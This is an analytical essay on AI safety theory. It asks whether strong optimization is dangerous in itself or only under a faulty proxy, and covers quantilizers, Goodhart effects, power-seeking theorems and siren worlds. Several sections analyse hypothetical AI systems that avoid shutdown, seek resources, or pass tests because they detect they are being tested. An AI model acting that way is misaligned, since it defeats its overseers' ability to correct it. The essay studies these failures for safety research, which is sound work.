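# Does the danger of powerful AI search lie in its strength or in a faulty objective?

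## Mild optimization and the argument that it is too weak to matter

In AI safety research, optimization means searching a set of options, such as plans, answers to a question or pieces of code, for one that scores highly by some measure. The search can happen in training, when an algorithm adjusts a system until its outputs score well, or in use, when the system generates candidates and keeps a good one. An option's true value is how good it is by the standard the designers care about. Designers can almost never write down everything they care about, so they give the system a proxy, which is a score to optimize in place of the true value.

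Mild optimization means deliberately limiting how hard a system searches, instead of having it take the highest-scoring option. *Mild optimization*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about making AI systems do what their designers intend, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a full-strength one keeps going because, in an uncertain world, it can always do something more to make it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink.

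Telling the system to settle for "good enough" doesn't fix this by itself. If it may accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, then a plan with a 99.999999% chance also qualifies, however extreme it is. Arbital points out that building a second AI that maximizes may qualify too. Proposals for mild optimization therefore limit how the system chooses a plan as well as the target it aims for.

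The usual criticism is that a system kept this close to ordinary behaviour will never do anything of great consequence. This criticism depends on the assumption, often unstated, that letting the system search further would be dangerous. Some people think far-reaching search is dangerous whatever it aims at, while others think it is dangerous only when the proxy is wrong. Who is right determines whether the criticism is a reason to despair of strong AI systems or to build better proxies.

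### Three outputs and a faulty score

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives about the smallest example of the problem. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways, and the table shows how likely the unmodified model is to produce each one. These probabilities are the base distribution, which is how likely a trusted source, such as a person or the unmodified model, would be to produce each option.

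| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy score | Proxy error (proxy minus true value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Gans builds the proxy as 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that human raters rewarded. Output C has the lowest true value of the three outputs but the most of that feature, so it scores slightly higher than A and B on the proxy. Nobody would notice the problem on the base distribution, because C rarely appears, A beats B on both the proxy and true value, and the correlation between those two measures is about 0.88.

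The simplest way to optimize for the proxy score is best-of-n, which draws n options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that an option wins. It is the probability that all n draws score no higher than that option, minus the probability that they all score strictly lower. Here, C wins whenever it is drawn, which has probability $1-0.98^n$. A wins with probability $0.98^n-0.49^n$, and B wins only if every draw is B, which has probability $0.49^n$.

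With five draws, A wins 87.6% of the time, C 9.6% and B 2.8%. The expected true value is then 0.876 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.6 + 0.096 × 0.4, or about 0.84. The same sum for other values of n, and for a proxy that equals the true value exactly, gives this:

| Draws (n) | Expected true value, faulty proxy | Expected true value, exact proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
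| 100 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

A little selection on the faulty proxy helps, because it mostly chooses A over B. The benefit peaks at four draws. From nineteen draws on, the result is worse than with no selection, and with a hundred draws the search finds C 87% of the time. With the exact proxy, the expected true value rises to 0.9 and stays there.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Gans quotes in its familiar form: "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". The table shows how a high correlation across ordinary options can weaken under selection, because selection changes which options occur and favours those whose scores are too high.

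Gans himself applies the pressure through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that shifts a model towards higher-scoring outputs and penalizes it for drifting from its base distribution. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, each output's final probability is proportional to its base probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its proxy score. A smaller $\lambda$ means harder optimization. The expected true value is 0.86 at $\lambda=0.05$ and 0.55 at $\lambda=0.005$, and it falls to 0.4 as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the model produces only C. The rise and fall in true value therefore occurs with this method as well as with best-of-n.

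The example also shows that a proxy's accuracy depends on the search. An accurate objective is a proxy whose error stays small on the options that the search reaches. If Gans's scores for A and B matched the true values and C scored 0.95, the proxy would be wrong on only 2% of what the model ordinarily produces, and a person who checked a few dozen ordinary outputs might well find no error. A search with n = 100 would still return C most of the time, so the same proxy is accurate enough for one draw but badly inaccurate for a hundred.

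### The quantilizer and its guarantee

The best-known design for a mild optimizer is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. It imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q shrinks towards zero.

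In the three-output example with q = 0.5, the top half of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score, contains all of C (0.02) and nearly all of A (0.48 out of 0.49). The quantilizer therefore returns C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time, for an expected true value of 0.88, which is a little better than best-of-n at any n. With q = 0.1, it returns C 20% of the time and the expected value drops to 0.80. With q = 0.02, the top fraction contains only C, so the quantilizer always returns C.

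What makes the design interesting is a guarantee that holds even when nobody knows what is wrong with the proxy. Write $p(a)$ for the base probability of option $a$ and $P(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An option inside the top fraction has its probability scaled up by $1/q$, because the quantilizer spreads all of its choices over a slice that originally held only q of the probability. An option below the slice gets zero, and one that straddles the edge gets something in between. So for every option

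$$P(a)\le \frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be any cost whatever that attaches to the options, including one that has never occurred to the designers. Multiply both sides by $c(a)$ and add up over all options:

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected cost of a $q$-quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times that of its base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the limit as ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. If people very rarely cause a disaster when they attempt some task, a system that picks from the top tenth of what people would do causes one at most ten times as often.

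Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains why the random choice matters. He treats the true value as the proxy plus a hidden part that the designers left out, and assumes that the hidden part can only subtract. If the average hidden loss on the base distribution is $k$, a quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most $k/q$, so its expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus $k/q$. A maximizer has no such guarantee because it puts all of its probability on a single option, and if that option is rare enough in the base distribution, its hidden loss can be enormous while barely affecting $k$. Carey also restates Taylor's proof that quantilizing gives the highest expected proxy score when there is a cap on how many times likelier any option may become than it was in the base distribution. The best procedure under that cap is to raise the top-ranked options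 to the cap and drop the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, though, so it helps only if that distribution can be trusted. If the base distribution's expected harm is already high, a limit of ten times that harm gives little protection. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The great harms and great benefits of ordinary behaviour may roughly cancel out there, and a quantilizer could multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

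The bound also weakens with repeated use. Two independent choices from the top tenth make some pairs of actions a hundred times as likely, and twelve such choices make some sequences $10^{12}$ times as likely. If the harm comes from the sequence as a whole, a system that is mild at every step can still be extreme over a dozen steps. The safe way to apply the bound is to quantilize over whole plans.

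A designer also needs a base distribution to sample from. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests prompting a model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would carry out the task, then drawing several samples and returning the top one. He observes that this produces a tradeoff between capabilities and safety. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems to fit its role in what follows.

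### How to measure selection strength

Selection strength is how far a search departs from the base distribution. For a quantilizer, it is naturally measured in bits. Each halving of q adds one bit, so the strength is $\log_2(1/q)$, which is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 40 bits at q = $10^{-12}$.

Researchers who work on language models more often use the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a system that picks options with probabilities $P(a)$ where the base distribution has $p(a)$, it is

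$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{p(a)},$$

the average, over the options the system picks, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A quantilizer whose cut falls neatly between two options makes everything it can pick exactly $1/q$ times likelier, so its KL divergence is $\log(1/q)$. If the cut goes through an option, the divergence is slightly smaller (0.97 bits instead of 1 for the 0.5-quantilizer above).

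Several papers gave the KL divergence for best-of-n as $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is an upper bound and can be very loose. Their counterexample is a coin toss where heads scores 1 and tails scores 0. Selection can at most make heads certain, which is a divergence of $\ln 2$, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overstates the divergence for Gans's three outputs. At n = 100 it gives 3.6 nats (5.2 bits), while the actual figure is about 3.1 nats (4.5 bits). The actual divergence cannot exceed 5.6 bits at any n, because that is its value when the search returns C every time. The formula is close to right when the model has a vast number of possible outputs, each of them improbable, and n is not too large.

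Best-of-n has the same guarantee as the quantilizer, with n in place of $1/q$. An option with base probability $p$ appears among n draws with probability at most $np$, and it can be chosen only if it appears. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Youssef Mroueh, 2024) bounds a family of divergences for best-of-n. At the extreme end of that family, which measures the largest increase in any option's probability, the bound tends to $\log n$, which agrees with the factor of n above.

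Limiting only the KL divergence from the base distribution gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer, because KL divergence is an average over options, while a quantilizer caps how much the probability of each option can rise. Suppose a plan has base probability $10^{-12}$, and a system chooses it 1% of the time but otherwise follows the base distribution. The system's KL divergence is only about 0.22 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q near 0.8 and would choose the plan with a probability of at most $1.25\times10^{-12}$. The first system is therefore at least 8 billion times as likely to choose the plan, even though KL divergence rates both as equally close to ordinary behaviour.

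### The argument against usefulness

Arbital briefly raises the objection that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them. The following example uses purely illustrative numbers to show the argument.

1. Transformative plans, such as a workable plan for curing cancer, are extremely improbable under the base distribution. Say that all of them together have a base probability of $10^{-12}$.
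2. A quantilizer makes no option more than $1/q$ times likelier than it was. To produce a transformative plan reliably it therefore needs q near $10^{-12}$, even if the proxy ranks those plans at the very top.
3. Plans that would do grave harm are rare as well. Say that they have a base probability of $10^{-9}$.
4. At q = $10^{-12}$, the bound on the chance of a harmful plan is $10^{12}\times10^{-9}=1{,}000$. No probability is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.
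5. With a large q, then, the quantilizer is useless, and with a small q it is unprotected.

Intermediate settings don't help, as a few values of q show.

| q | Selection strength | Highest possible chance of a transformative plan | Bound on the chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 6.6 bits | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | 23 bits | $10^{-5}$ | 1% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 30 bits | 0.1% | 100% |
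| $10^{-12}$ | 40 bits | 100% | 1,000 (no constraint) |

The quantilizer's guarantee against harm runs out at 30 bits, before the quantilizer becomes useful at 40. Changing q scales the bound on harm and the ceiling on success by the same factor, since each is a base probability divided by q, so the bound is always a thousand times the ceiling. This result depends on the assumption that harmful plans are more common than transformative ones. If the base probability of harmful plans were $10^{-15}$, the bound at q = $10^{-12}$ would be one in a thousand, and the quantilizer would be useful while its guarantee still held. Nobody has measured either probability for any real task, but the critic's assumption is natural because there are many more ways to wreck something complicated than to improve it greatly.

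Best-of-n has the same problem. With $10^{12}$ draws, the chance of getting at least one transformative plan is about 63%, and a 95% chance would take three times as many draws. Splitting the work into a chain of mild steps, each drawn from the top tenth, doesn't help either. Twelve such steps reach about 40 bits, but the bound on the whole sequence also grows to $10^{12}$.

The claim in step 1 is disputed. Carey, for example, thought it an open question whether a quantilizer could perform some realistic and pivotal tasks. But suppose the claim is true.

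### What the lapsed guarantee leaves open

Even then, step 5 does not follow from step 4. Step 4 shows only that a certain proof no longer works. Calling the system "unprotected" in a worrying sense requires some reason to think it will actually pick harmful plans. A bound of 1,000 does not provide one, because it is consistent with a harm rate of zero as well as a harm rate of 100%.

Gans's three outputs illustrate this. If output C has a cost of 1 and A and B have none, the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.02. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 then has a cost bound of 50 × 0.02 = 1, which gives no protection because 1 is already the highest possible cost. With the faulty proxy, the quantilizer returns C every time, at a cost of 1. With the exact proxy, it returns A every time, at a cost of 0. The bound protects neither system, and both have the same base distribution, q and selection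 strength (5.6 bits), so the difference in cost comes from the proxy.

This can happen because the derivation of the bound uses the fact that no option becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier, but nothing about how the proxy ranks the options. That makes the bound very useful when we don't understand the proxy. But it also means the bound is the same for a good proxy and a terrible one, so its failure at high selection strength doesn't show which kind a system has.

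Something else has to fill the hole, and there are two candidates.

The strength view holds that searching far into the tail of possible plans is dangerous whatever objective guides the search, so the extra selection needed to get from 30 bits to 40 is itself the hazard. Its supporters can cite Turner and Tadepalli (2022). *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* found that a range of quite dissimilar decision procedures tend to seek power, provided that they can be redirected towards many different goals. That result is about procedures and the range of goals they might have, so a claim about search depth needs further argument. Arbital often comes close to the strength view too, warning that very powerful optimization puts a lot of stress on a system's potential weaknesses and flaws. But that warning is about flawed systems, and the same entry grants that the ideal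 would be a safety measure that held up under unlimited optimization. It recommends mildness because a prudent engineer assumes that there is a flaw somewhere.

The proxy view is that strong search is dangerous only because, and only to the extent that, its objective is inaccurate. In the limiting case of Carey's analysis, the average hidden loss $k$ is zero, so no option that the base distribution produces has any hidden loss, and the designer can take the best one, however rare it is. On this view, the argument against mild optimization is missing a premise about the proxy, roughly that its errors are large and positive on the options that 40 bits of selection would reach. That premise may well be true of a given system, but it would still need to be shown, and better engineering might make it false.

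Both worries were there from the start. Among the things that quantilizers might avert, MIRI lists an AI system that lowers cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness. That is a proxy error, since the score counted only cancer cases. MIRI also lists a superintelligent system that seizes control of resources because nearly any goal would give it an incentive to do so, which is much closer to the view that the danger lies in the search's strength. A quantilizer guards against both by making it unlikely that the system does anything bizarre, so its designers never had to say which they feared more, but anyone who proposes to go beyond the quantilizer's range does.

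The definitions already give some reason to doubt the strength view. If a proxy equals the true value on every option, with all side effects counted, then the top-ranked option can't be bad by the designers' own standard. A defender of the strength view has to locate the danger outside the ranking, for instance in what the system does to carry out the search. It might create further optimizers inside itself or in the world, which Arbital treats as a serious possibility. A defender who replies instead that nobody will ever have such a proxy has accepted the proxy view and added the claim that every proxy will be flawed.

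## Arguments about plans: is far-reaching search dangerous whatever its goal?

The strength view is correct only if some danger remains when the objective ranks plans accurately. Several well-known arguments about powerful planners seem to describe such a danger, because they concern plans, searches and programs and hardly mention objectives. We can test each argument by supposing that its system has an accurate objective and asking whether anything bad would still happen.

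### Plans that gather resources

The oldest of these arguments is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) traces it to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. A capable system with almost any long-term goal does better if it stays switched on, acquires resources and improves itself. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) repeats Marvin Minsky's example of an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and converts the Earth and its inhabitants into computing hardware.

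An accurate objective would remove the danger in this example. The designers care far more about the inhabitants than about one proof, so a plan that kills everyone would rank near the bottom, and a stronger search would be less likely to return it. The system would still need computers, but it would rent them. Minsky's agent is dangerous because its score counts the proof but not the people, which is a proxy error.

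Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain why the need for resources persists. Once somebody imposes a goal on a system that acts over a long period, certain conditions become necessary for reaching it. Fourie concludes that people should manage these tendencies rather than try to eliminate them. That seems right, but a need for resources isn't harmful in itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* describes a robot mapmaker whose owners want it to prevent its own deactivation.

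Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a stronger version of this argument in his 2021 discussions with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that the danger comes from the plan, and that the kind of system that produced it hardly matters. In his view, steering the world into one narrow outcome takes the same kind of work whether the outcome is curing a disease or overthrowing a government, so even a system that only writes plans for people to carry out could write a disastrous one. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay on this argument, says the problem is that "it's hard to specify a search for powerful plans that don't kill everyone".

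The word "specify" is a large concession. It takes little information to describe a plan that works and a great deal to describe everything people value, so most plans that achieve something hard will harm something people care about. Suppose all of that is true, and that only one in a thousand of the transformative plans from the previous section, which have a combined base probability of $10^{-12}$, is harmless. A search that looks only for success, and picks at random among the plans that succeed, does harm 99.9% of the time. A search with an accurate objective looks for the harmless plans, whose combined probability is $10^{-15}$, and needs about 50 bits of selection to find them, compared with 40 for the other search.

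So if most working plans are harmful, a safe search has to go further than an unsafe one. The extra ten bits are needed to rule out the harmful plans, and they help only if the objective accurately distinguishes those plans from safe ones. That may be extremely hard, but the difficulty lies in the accuracy of the objective.

The argument also doesn't make clear which goals it covers. Its structure stays the same if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win at chess", yet a chess program can search very deeply without threatening anyone, because all of its options are moves on a board. If the goal is "take over the galaxy", the conclusion is nearly trivial. The danger must therefore depend on something about the task. Yudkowsky answers that the thinking behind good science has much in common with the thinking behind taking over the world, so people who don't see the overlap will overestimate how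 capable they can make a system at one without making it capable of the other. He may be right, but this is a claim about what a system would be able to do, and an accurate objective determines which of its abilities it uses.

### What the power theorems count

Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states and actions that move an agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for what an optimal policy earns from state $s$. The power of a state is then

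$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

which is how well an agent in that state could do on average over many possible goals, leaving out the reward for where it already stands. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, because the agent gets whatever that one state happens to be worth. A state where the agent can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

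The main theorems compare choices by counting how many goals favour each one. Any reward function has variants, formed by swapping which states get which rewards. If the lasting outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, at least as many variants favour the first choice as the second. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with no further options, while staying on leaves it with many, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown under most variants.

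In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent needn't be optimal if its decision procedure is retargetable. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever some setting makes it choose from a small set of outcomes, swapping parts of that setting makes it choose from a larger set. If each such setting yields $n$ different swapped versions, and no two settings share any, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. The result covers maximizers, minimizers, and satisficers that pick at random among outcomes above a threshold. It also covers best-of-n and quantilizers, but the proof for those two assumes a uniform base distribution over the outcomes.

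That assumption matters a great deal for mild optimization. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their result with three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0. If one outcome is accepting shutdown and the other two are different ways of staying on, there are six ways to assign the values. The table compares a maximizer with two quantilizers, one with a uniform base distribution and one that draws on a trusted source that accepts shutdown 98% of the time.

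| Rank of shutdown by the agent's goal | Number of goals | Maximizer avoids shutdown | Quantilizer with uniform base, q = 1/3 | Quantilizer with trusted base, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 2 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Worst | 2 | 100% | 100% | 4% |

With the uniform base, the quantilizer behaves exactly like the maximizer here and avoids shutdown under four of the six goals. With the trusted base, it accepts shutdown at least 96% of the time whatever its goal, because the bound from the previous section limits how far it can depart from that base. Nobody who builds a quantilizer for safety would choose a uniform base, so the theorem does not count against the design.

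It also doesn't show that danger rises with selection strength. An agent that picks among the three outcomes at random, with no selection for its goal, stays on two times out of three. Strength matters because it lets an agent reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where far more final screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that can reach them will leave the room under most goals. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the room, whatever reward it is given. With an algorithm that explores better, changing the reward can direct the agent to the rest of the level. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore to seek power.

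Both results concern most goals, but designers don't choose their goal at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some variants are likelier to occur in practice than others. If accepting shutdown is best by the true value and the objective is accurate, the system accepts it, even if many other goals would have led it to refuse. The theorems do show that if designers miss their intended goal in some haphazard way, the goal they hit will probably favour staying on and keeping options open. The proxy view can easily accept this as a reason to think that proxy errors may be harmful.

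A system with an accurate objective might correctly calculate that it should stay on, but its overseers couldn't distinguish it from a system with a faulty objective that had reached the same conclusion. They may therefore want both systems to accept shutdown. An accurate objective would then have to include the value of letting uncertain overseers stay in charge.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong's argument about "siren worlds" starts with a malevolent superintelligence that can act only by proposing designs for the future, which people inspect and then accept or reject. It would design a world that looks better the longer anyone studies it, while hiding enormous suffering in details no inspector reaches. Armstrong then removes the superintelligence from the scenario. If such a world is possible, it is already among the options, and a search through all possible futures for the one inspectors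 like best may find it even if nobody intends harm. A more common hazard is what he calls a "marketing world", which need not hide any atrocity but is optimized entirely to make a good impression.

Better inspection doesn't obviously help, because if the inspectors add automated checks, summary statistics and trick questions, the search favours worlds that pass those too. Armstrong recommends limiting the search. A thousand random worlds are very unlikely to include a siren, but they probably don't include a good world either, and he guesses that finding a good one would take a trillion. He also suggests choosing among the worlds that people could reach through 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million options, many of them presumably tolerable.

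The strength of this argument depends on how common sirens are relative to excellent worlds, which the argument leaves open. Suppose that excellent worlds have a base probability of $10^{-12}$, sirens have a base probability of $10^{-15}$, and a siren beats an excellent world whenever both turn up. With $3\times10^{12}$ draws, the search has a 95% chance of finding at least one excellent world and only a 0.3% chance of finding a siren. With $10^{16}$ draws, it is almost certain to return a siren. A wide range of search in between gives very good results. If sirens are ten times as common as excellent worlds, that range doesn't exist. One could argue that sirens should be rare, since a siren has to contain both the horror and the machinery for concealing it. Marketing worlds don't have to meet this requirement, so they could easily be more common.

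But whatever the ratio is, siren worlds win only because the inspectors misjudge their value. Armstrong makes an exception for inspection criteria that are perfect. With an accurate objective, a siren world ranks among the worst options, and drawing more worlds makes it less likely to win. His argument is one of the best reasons to think that accuracy gets harder to maintain as a search widens, since each new batch of options may contain a bad one that passes the checks. It does not show that wide search would be dangerous if the checks stayed accurate.

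A siren world might win people over by changing what they care about as they study it. If the designers define "true value" as whatever they would approve of after a long look, the siren world has no proxy error, so the definition is plainly wrong. True value has to be defined by a standard that the options can't alter, which is also a substantial demand on the objective.

### Programs with goals of their own

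Training an AI system is a search over programs. The training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a network and keeps changes that improve its score. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to the possibility that the resulting program is itself an optimizer, with a goal that differs from the one the developers scored it on. The developers' side of the problem is usually called outer alignment, which Fourie describes as getting the explicit objective right. Inner alignment means that the learned goal matches that objective.

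An accurate score may not be enough here. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in buildings where the correct address always has a green door. One program takes each parcel to the address on its label, while another takes it to the nearest green door. Both deliver every parcel correctly over ten thousand training runs, so an accurate score rates them equally and gives the search no basis for choosing the first. On a street where the wrong house has a green door, the second program will competently deliver the parcel there. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Fourie notes that it differs from other failures to generalize because the system keeps its skills.

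A wrongly learned goal becomes a serious worry if it is broad and the program is good at planning, since the arguments about resources then apply to that goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into a capable agent. They also cite a 2022 essay by Turner, which argues that training on a reward needn't produce an agent that pursues the reward. The reward changes the network during training, but the network may pursue something else in new situations.

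Whether this counts against the proxy view depends on whether the options are deliveries or programs. If they are deliveries, the score had no error and the danger was still there. Treating them as programs fits better, since the search was choosing a program. The true value of a program is how well it does wherever people use it, so the green-door program's perfect training score was too high. But this makes an accurate objective far harder to get, because the developers would have to score how a program behaves in situations that nobody has staged yet, including ones where the program can detect that training is over.

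Searching harder could reduce this problem or make it worse. More training on more varied streets would eliminate the green-door program. It might also find more capable programs, and a capable program with a broad goal of its own could do well in every test because it understood that it was being tested. Neither effect follows from search depth alone, and conceptual argument doesn't establish which is larger.

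Searching over programs has another danger, which doesn't depend on any error in the score. To score a program, developers usually have to run it. Suppose that one candidate in ten thousand does something harmful when it runs, and that a perfect scorer then rejects it. A search through a hundred candidates causes 0.01 harmful runs on average, while a search through a million causes a hundred. Even if the program finally chosen is entirely good, the damage has already happened. A supporter of the strength view could fairly cite this case, because the expected harm grows in proportion to the number of candidates however accurate the objective is. Ranking plans without carrying them out doesn't have this risk, unless reading a plan is itself hazardous, as it would be with a siren world. For programs, the obvious precaution is to run candidates where they can't affect anything outside. How much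 search is safe then depends on how well the containment works.

### Correct designs in other hands

Suppose all of this goes well, and a laboratory has a strong optimizer that does what its operators want. Someone with bad intentions might steal it, buy it, or be running the laboratory. An accurate objective then makes things worse, because one that left out something important might have caused that person's plans to fail.

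Proxy error is a mismatch between what people want from a system and what they told it to pursue. The thief has no such mismatch, so it would stretch the term to call the thief's objective a proxy with a huge error because it is far from the designers' true value. The thief and the designers want different things, and better engineering of objectives can't fix that disagreement.

Misuse also gives little support to the strength view. A stronger system does more for whoever controls it, which raises the stakes for good uses as well as bad ones. Mild optimization protects against misuse only if someone who steals the system can't undo it, and a thief can make a quantilizer optimize harder by lowering q. Locks, access rules and the law seem better suited to preventing misuse. A design that works for only one purpose would also help more than a small change in q. Turner and Tadepalli attribute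 the usefulness of general agents to the ease of directing them at many tasks, which also makes such agents attractive to steal.

### Designers who reject maximizing

Some designers would give up maximizing. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician, and his collaborators have worked on aspiration-based agents, which aim to bring some quantity within a target range instead of making it as large as possible. An agent asked to produce about a hundred units of something has no reason to produce a million.

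However, a target alone doesn't keep the agent from choosing extreme plans. Suppose that one plan yields 80 units and another, which takes over the factory next door, yields 1,000. An agent that must achieve an average of 100 can do so exactly by choosing the takeover about 2.2% of the time (20/920) and the first plan otherwise. The agent needs another rule for choosing among the ways to hit the target, such as a preference for plans with little effect on anything else. That rule is also a score with its own errors, although an error in a secondary rule may do less damage when the agent has no reason to push the main quantity upwards.

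People reach this position for different reasons. For those who expect every proxy to be flawed, aspirations are a sensible hedge, and the case for them weakens as objectives improve. Someone who rejects maximizing as such must object even to an agent that maximizes the true value. They might object to how the agent chooses, perhaps because it leaves people no say. But that objection appeals to something people value, which a complete account of the true value would include.

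### The case for strong search

Eric Drexler has argued almost the reverse of the strength view, that strong optimization can tightly constrain a system. When the goal is a design that does a job with few resources, a strong search removes the spare memory, unused abilities and unnecessary steps that a weak search would leave in, because they use resources without contributing to the task.

The pink car from the previous section shows how this could work. Suppose a pink car is worth 1 to the designers. One coat of paint succeeds with probability 0.999 and uses 1 unit of resources, while painting the car and then posting guards succeeds with probability 0.9999 and uses 1,000 units. A maximizer whose objective counts only the car posts the guards. If the objective also subtracts 0.00001 for each unit used, the single coat scores 0.99899 and the guarded car 0.98990, so the maximizer paints the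 car and stops. Searching harder between those two plans does not change the result. The new objective makes the maximizer behave like a mild optimizer without limiting its selection strength.

But the charge has to cover everything the plan uses. If the system can talk the neighbours into guarding the car for nothing, it gets the higher success rate while being charged only 1 unit, and scores 0.99989. A strong search will find this plan even if a weak one might not. Drexler's claim is therefore most convincing for bounded tasks where designers can measure nearly all of the resources used, such as the running time and memory of a piece of software. For an open-ended task that involves people, the claim depends on how complete the measurement is, which is the issue the proxy view raises.

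In 2022, Turner proposed a different solution when he argued against building agents that search for whatever their evaluator rates highest. A cook who wants the best possible score from a critic has a reason to bribe the critic, while a cook who wants diners to enjoy their meal does not. In the same way, an agent that searches for high ratings always has a reason to look for errors in its evaluator, and the more capable it is, the more it finds. Turner concludes that designers should try to produce agents that care about the intended outcome itself, rather than try to build an evaluator that no amount of search can fool.

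This usefully corrects the siren-world argument, which assumes an agent of the second kind. But the first cook also has to choose between menus, using fallible judgement. If the cook considered $10^{16}$ menus and served the most appealing one, that menu would probably appeal because of a flaw in the cook's judgement, even though the cook was not looking for one. Real cooks are safe from this partly because they think of only a few dozen menus, nearly all of them ordinary. So Turner's agents would not deliberately hunt for errors, but in a very broad search they would still need either accurate judgement or a limited supply of candidates, which is a form of mild optimization.

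### The exchange between Worley and Manheim

Gordon Worley's essay *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* gives a pessimistic version of the proxy view. It combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. If ten options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54, so someone who picks that option expects 1.54 on average but gets 0. Worley argues that most existing proposals for aligning AI optimize something observable that isn't exactly what people want, so they are unlikely to succeed under enough optimization pressure. He tentatively exempts methods like debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, if they are designed carefully enough.

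He also doubts two more general solutions. The first is quantilizing, which he suspects optimizes too little, and he says it isn't clear how a system could then do better than picking at random. That doubt seems too strong, because in the three-output example of the previous section, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 raised the expected true value from 0.74 to 0.88 using the faulty proxy. The second is optimizing the target directly, which he doubts is possible because people only ever have observations, not the target itself.

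David Manheim, who has classified the forms of Goodhart's law, replied that Worley was too quick to dismiss both. He thinks designers can make a system's picture of reality accurate enough that its errors cause no serious misalignment. The remaining problem is matching the measured goals to the true ones, which he calls hard but not fundamentally impossible. He also suggests giving a system several different measures and letting it act only when an option improves on some of them without worsening any. A flaw in one measure then isn't enough to get a bad option accepted. If each of five measures had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a given harm, all five would miss it once in $10^{15}$ cases. But measures that people design tend to miss the same harms, so the real protection would be much weaker.

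Others in the thread questioned whether the curse does any harm. In the example with ten worthless options, the person who optimized was disappointed but ended up exactly as well off as one who chose at random. If some options really are better and the errors are of a similar kind for all of them, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. One commenter imagined a system that only ranks options and never predicts how good any of them will be. Its choices can't fall short of a prediction, yet they are the same ones a predicting system would make. Another pointed out that the curse also applies to buying apples at a grocery store, so the curse alone isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. The errors would also have to be much larger for some options than for others, with the large errors among the options that score highest.

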